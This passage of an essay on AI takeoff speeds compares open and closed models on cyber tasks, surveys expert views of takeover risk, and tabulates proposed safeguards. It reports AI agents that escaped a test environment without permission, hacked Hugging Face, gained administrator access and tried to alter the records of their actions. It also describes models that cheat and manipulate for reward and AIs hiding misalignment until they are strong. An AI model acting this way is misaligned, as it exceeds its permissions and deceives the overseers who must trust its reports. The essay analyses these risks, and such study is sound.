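A general index may hide larger gaps in the abilities that matter most for a strategic advantage. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier.

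GLM-5.2 was further behind on the network attacks. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests, and because a model that stops partway might lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

The resulting gap of four to seven months was narrower than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. But AISI warned against assuming that open models would match the unusually large jumps Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open model on cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the best closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight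 models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index. The tests differ too much to show whether the gap had widened since July.

A model that is months behind the leader can still do harm. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot recall them or monitor how people use them. This kind of harm depends on whether the trailing model is capable enough to cause it, however far ahead the leader may be.

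### What public rankings miss

All these comparisons involve models that outsiders can test. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use new systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may understate the true gap for the same reason, and cites evidence that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones. In the summer of 2026, its data listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with no ECI score, although METR had already tested the model.

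If a leader uses each model for three months before releasing it, a rival four months behind the leader's public model is seven months behind its newest one. This increases the leader's advantage from a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 on the exponential curve, and from 5 to 8 on the hyperbolic curve with one month left. Rivals may have unreleased models too, so public scores could also exaggerate the lead of whichever company releases its models soonest.

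A company can give a few outsiders access to a model before everyone else. Anthropic let partners it chose for Project Glasswing use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the public could, which gave those defenders a head start. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos.

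Restrictions on public models can also leave defenders without help. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used Z.ai's open model GLM instead, @IT reports.

### Who has the chips

Model weights are of limited use without the computers to run them. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for serving the model has at least 64 AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla described the model as open but said most people who hold it can't run it. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. Most people who use large open models therefore rent them from companies that own suitable hardware.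 Those companies can compete on price, so access may be cheap, but a government or a chip owner could cut it off.

Chips matter even more if AI does the research, because a large stock of chips then magnifies a small technical lead. A leader that is twice as efficient as its rival, as on the hyperbolic curve with four months left, can run twice as many AI researchers with equal chips and twenty times as many with ten times the chips. In the second case, the rival will probably not stay on the same curve. If the rival stole the leader's weights, it would match the leader's efficiency but still have only a tenth of the chips.

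## What each view implies for catastrophic risk

A company with the best algorithms and the most chips could cause a catastrophe if its leaders used their AI to seize power or lost control of the AI. People's beliefs about takeoff affect how likely they think each outcome is and how much time they expect there would be to prevent it. But several steps in the arguments about danger don't depend on speed, so changing one's mind about takeoff may not much change one's estimate of the danger.

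### Yudkowsky's single critical attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why and correcting the design. Yudkowsky argues that this approach stops working once an AI can overpower the people who built it. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because failure at that level would kill everyone. The argument has five steps:

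1. Developers shape an AI's behaviour through training, which can leave it with goals they did not intend.
2. An AI with such goals would benefit from gaining resources and from stopping anyone who might switch it off.
3. While the AI is too weak to succeed, people survive its failures and can learn from them.
4. At some level of ability it could succeed. Developers have tried their safety methods only on weaker systems, and the methods now have to work in conditions nobody could rehearse.
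5. If the methods fail at that point, nobody gets to correct them.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't bring the probe back for repairs if a fault appears in space.

None of the five steps requires a fast takeoff. Speed matters in step 4 because it determines how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one. Suppose safety researchers need six months to understand and fix a flaw. By the time they finish, the newest system will be about 1.4 times as capable as the one they studied if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

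Gradual growth therefore gives developers more practice on systems close to the dangerous level. How much they learn depends on whether those systems misbehave openly. Chan and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test, each supposed to be working alone. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Developers can study a failure like that, but they would learn much less from an AI that realised it was too weak to succeed and behaved well until it was stronger.

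If many developers have similar systems, an AI would have to overpower its makers and the other AIs helping them. The critical attempt would then come later, when AIs are more capable, but there could be more such attempts. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance of at least one losing control would be about 40%. Whether that would be fatal depends on whether the other developers could contain the damage. They might fail if their own AIs had the same flaws.

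If capabilities grow gradually, the argument that people get only one critical attempt still holds, but it no longer supports near-certainty of disaster. That conclusion also requires the claim that people would learn too little from practicing on weaker systems and from those systems' help.

### How Christiano thinks people could lose control gradually

Christiano has long expected gradual growth to provide warnings and help. AI systems just below the dangerous level could look for flaws in other systems and do some of the research needed to align their successors. But in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, he explained how people could still lose control.

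AI is easiest to train on goals that people can measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual safety, so an AI trained on reported crimes might reduce the number of reports while crime stays the same. As AI takes over more decisions, the measured results may keep improving while people become less able to tell whether their lives are getting better. Training may also favour systems that seek influence, because influence helps them score well. Such systems would cooperate while people could correct them. A war or a major cyberattack might then cause many of them to fail at once, after society had come to depend on them too much to turn them off.

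This can happen without an intelligence explosion if people hand over decisions to AI systems faster than they learn to check the results. Faster growth makes the problem worse by leaving less time between a warning and the next generation of systems.

### Christiano's claims in November 2026

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. Christiano was more guarded in three lectures he gave in Toronto on 9–11 November, presented in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He said there was a "high risk" of a takeover within three years and a "meaningful risk" within 6 to 12 months, and he placed much of the danger later than that. By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what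 happens on Earth, and that even the American president could not stop them.

A week later, he gave Patel (2026) more precise estimates in *Paul Christiano*. The table also includes two estimates from September, which Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) takes from the technology site Gizmodo.

| Date | Event | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
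| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | – | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | – | 15% |
| 9 November | AI takeover | Development by the fastest and easiest route | About 50% |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | – | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | Well above 10% |
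| 16 November | Superintelligence within one year | Current path, with no slowdown | About one in three |

Christiano stressed that he had no quantitative model and that any number was a subjective opinion, but the figures are roughly consistent. If superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within a year, and an even chance of taking control soon afterwards, the risk of a takeover that year is about 17%. He expects the actual risk to be lower because he does not expect companies to take the fastest route.

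### What changed his mind

In an earlier interview, Christiano gave what Patel called "relatively modest timelines", with a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040 (*Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that his most obvious mistake was underestimating how fast AI would progress (*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

The two developments in the autumn of 2026 that changed his forecast most were AI's performance in mathematics and computer science research and METR's report on Anthropic. He told his Toronto audience that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than mathematics had advanced in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced as quickly. He read METR's report as evidence that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled despite diminishing returns and limited computing power.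 Infobae reports that he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, though he described the data as low-confidence.

That is a moderate change, from even odds to two to one. The mathematical results give it only limited support, because proofs are usually quicker to check than ideas in machine learning. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano acknowledged that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but pointed out that it also attracts more attention and investment.

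METR's finding of a doubling is more relevant, but it falls well short of the acceleration he fears. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, he said that fully automated research could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than there had been since the transformer appeared. Raj quotes from his statement in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Nine years of progress in six months would be 18 times the average pace over those nine years.

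Christiano always expected doubling times to shrink as AI took over research, and he now thinks this could happen very soon. He has not adopted Yudkowsky's view of a sudden jump. Mowshowitz writes that, apart from the dates, the world Christiano describes is much like the one Christiano might have described in 2016.

His reasons for expecting conflict with AI have little to do with speed. In Wiblin's summary, current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The Hugging Face agents also gained administrator access to the OpenAI system running their test. Wiblin says the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

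Christiano thinks an incident like the July attack could be hard to recover from if it involved a far more capable model. Mowshowitz expects many people to doubt this, and lists several ways such an incident could end. The AI might collect its reward and stop trying to keep control of the computers, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible. The July attack is good evidence that agents will break rules for a better score, but not that they would go on to try to gain permanent control.

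### Why he wants to slow down early

In Patel's summary, Christiano wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Wiblin says, a little more softly, that Christiano thinks we should "probably slow down now". In the first lecture, Christiano said we "may need to slow down or stop" development on its current course. A pause in algorithmic progress would still let companies sell the models they already have.

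He wants the pause to come early because of the risk of theft. Suppose a company builds a very capable model, finds it can't control the model, and stops developing it. If China or anyone else steals the model and continues, the company faces a rival with an equal system and can't stay paused without falling behind. Companies that want to be able to pause later therefore have to improve their security first.

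Mowshowitz doubts that a company could protect a model from a determined government while running it on three large cloud services across a substantial share of the world's chips. A model used only inside the company would be easier to protect. Security concerns could therefore lead companies to keep their best systems private, which would make it harder for outsiders to see how dangerous those systems are.

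The plan also depends on help from AI. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. People would then have to trust research by the systems they were trying to control.

### Hanson on law and changing values

Hanson expects many owners to have AI of similar ability, so he thinks a coup by one system is much less likely. In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, he argued that it matters more for machines to share our laws than our values. People already live safely among strangers with different values. Machines that traded with one another would also need laws against theft and violence, and they might hesitate to rob humans if doing so would weaken the laws that protected them.

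On this view, humans could live off their investments after machines took over most work, as pensioners do among younger workers. If the economy doubled every month and investments kept pace, they would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. People with no savings, pension or public support would be in serious trouble, because cheap machine labour would drive wages down.

Hanson takes gradual changes in values more seriously. Every generation has left the world to descendants with values it would have found strange or even repellent, and he sees AI as another kind of descendant. He has argued that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general. Values would drift at any speed of growth, but in a faster economy, changes that once took centuries could happen within one lifetime. Whether that is a catastrophe depends partly on how much people care about passing on their own values.

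The main objection is that the machines might coordinate against people. Laws protect a weak group only if those who enforce them have a reason to include it. European settlers generally respected one another's property while taking land from indigenous peoples. Machines could similarly trade peacefully among themselves after agreeing that humans no longer had any rights.

The Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can organise without permission. METR found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined in. But the agents all belonged to one company and were taking the same kind of test, so their behaviour shows little about whether AIs with rival owners would cooperate. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger if AIs differ and have many owners, and much weaker if most of the economy runs on copies of a few models.

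### Why sceptics prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, which they think gives people many opportunities to control it. A hospital or power company can test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and regulators can require such tests. An AI that followed its instructions without common sense would fail these tests long before anyone gave it much power.

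Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences that limit harm regardless of which model an attacker uses, an approach they call resilience. An AI asked to write a persuasive email may be unable to tell whether the user is advertising a product or trying to steal a password, but an email filter can look for suspicious links and senders. They warn that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed.

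Resilience is useful at any speed of takeoff, but people have less time to build it if AI improves quickly. Managing deployment offers less protection during AI research. For example, rules about which AI systems hospitals or power companies may use would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an internal test. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal research or do not specify what companies must report.

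People who doubt that AI will go rogue may still support a pause. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira interviews Stephen Casper, an AI governance researcher who is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence causing human extinction. Casper fears that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI and leave the public dependent on them. He supports a pause, taxes and regulation, but wants less research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, because success would make those creators more powerful.

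### Three ways an explosion could cause harm

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could increase the danger. The one most directly related to speed is that capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attack and defence. Biology is different because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. If designing a vaccine takes two months and producing and distributing it takes ten, AI that made the design instantaneous would only shorten the response from twelve months to ten. The order of advances matters too, since AI that can help make biological weapons might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

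People could also lose oversight of AI research. As they do less of it, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned AI could corrupt its successors or spread to computers outside its developer's control. All of this could happen during gradual automation, but an intelligence explosion would give people less time to notice and regain control.

Finally, an explosion could weaken checks on power. Governments and companies restrain one another only if none can vastly outthink the rest. A state that expected a rival to gain a decisive military lead might attack first. Inside a country, leaders with secret access to advanced AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. If AI also did the work of officials and soldiers, anyone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate. Ordinary automation could also take over that work slowly,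 without an explosion.

Chan and colleagues also describe ways these risks could be smaller. AI might become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it was superhuman at everything, which would give society more time to respond. It might also speed up safety research, and the need for experiments, materials and regulatory approval would still slow new technologies. They recommend that governments prepare in advance, because AI would improve faster than policymakers normally act.

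### Cotra on the physical world

Many people who are relaxed about catastrophic risk now expect human-level AI within ten years. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that they still disagree with the pessimists about speed, but that the disagreement is now about how quickly AI would then transform the physical world.

Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years' worth of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI first improves itself for months with little visible change in physical technology, then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs automated factories and other physical infrastructure,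 so people see signs of it earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, with AI speeding research up modestly or only preventing a slowdown.

How fast technology advances affects how dangerous a lead would be. A six-month lead puts a country fifty years ahead if physical technology advances by a hundred years in each calendar year, but only one year ahead if it advances by two. Cotra reasons similarly about extinction, which is easier to imagine if AI can readily create a devastating plague and the machines it would need to survive without people.

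Her argument explains why two people can agree on when AI will reach human level and disagree completely about the danger, but it doesn't cover all of the disagreement. Casper doesn't expect AI to transform technology that quickly or to escape control, but still wants a pause. Christiano's takeover scenario includes new weapons, but also hacking, political persuasion and drones, some of which an AI could use before factories or laboratories had changed much.

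### Smith's case for arguing about something else

Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that the debate over an intelligence explosion matters less than it seems. If an explosion is possible, he thinks it will happen, because governments might slow AI down but would never stop it completely. Halving the pace might move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He doubts the delay would help much, because alignment research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began, and the superintelligent AI would choose its own alignment.

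Smith also points out that AI is already improving quickly enough to become superhuman in most fields within a few years. Nobody calls its rapid progress in mathematics an intelligence explosion, and he does not see why a real one would be clearly more dangerous than the current pace of improvement.

The second argument is the better one. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that the danger does not require rapid self-improvement, which suggests that evidence against an explosion should reassure people only a little. A delay could achieve more than the first argument implies. Christiano wants time to improve security and oversight before an explosion starts, while human researchers can still contribute. The AI would run on chips that people own, so developers might also be able to limit an explosion once it began, at least for as long as people kept control of those chips.

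Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If China refused, the organisation would want America to resume as slowly as it could without losing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

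Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, but he also warns against plans that would fail if building it took longer.

### Which safeguards each view favours

People who expect little warning generally want restrictions before dangerous systems exist, while those who expect widespread ownership or slow adoption put more trust in law and ordinary regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international halt with strict monitoring of chips, and suggest that the threshold for monitoring could be as low as eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Hanson has proposed making AI developers liable for harm and requiring them to buy insurance, with extra damages if the harm resembled the early stages of a runaway AI.

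| View | Main safeguards | Position on slowing or pausing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | International ban on building superintelligence; monitoring of chips | Stop now, worldwide |
| Christiano | Stronger security and alignment; shared evidence and safety standards; international coordination | Slow down now, so that a later pause remains possible |
| Lifland | International slowdown agreement | Pause research immediately, then negotiate |
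| Chan and colleagues | Reporting on automated AI research; preparation for its effects | Develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion |
| Hanson | Law and property rights; liability and compulsory insurance | Opposes a pause |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Resilience; testing and regulation of AI in use | Oppose drastic limits on development |
| Casper | Taxes and regulation to limit corporate power | Supports a pause |
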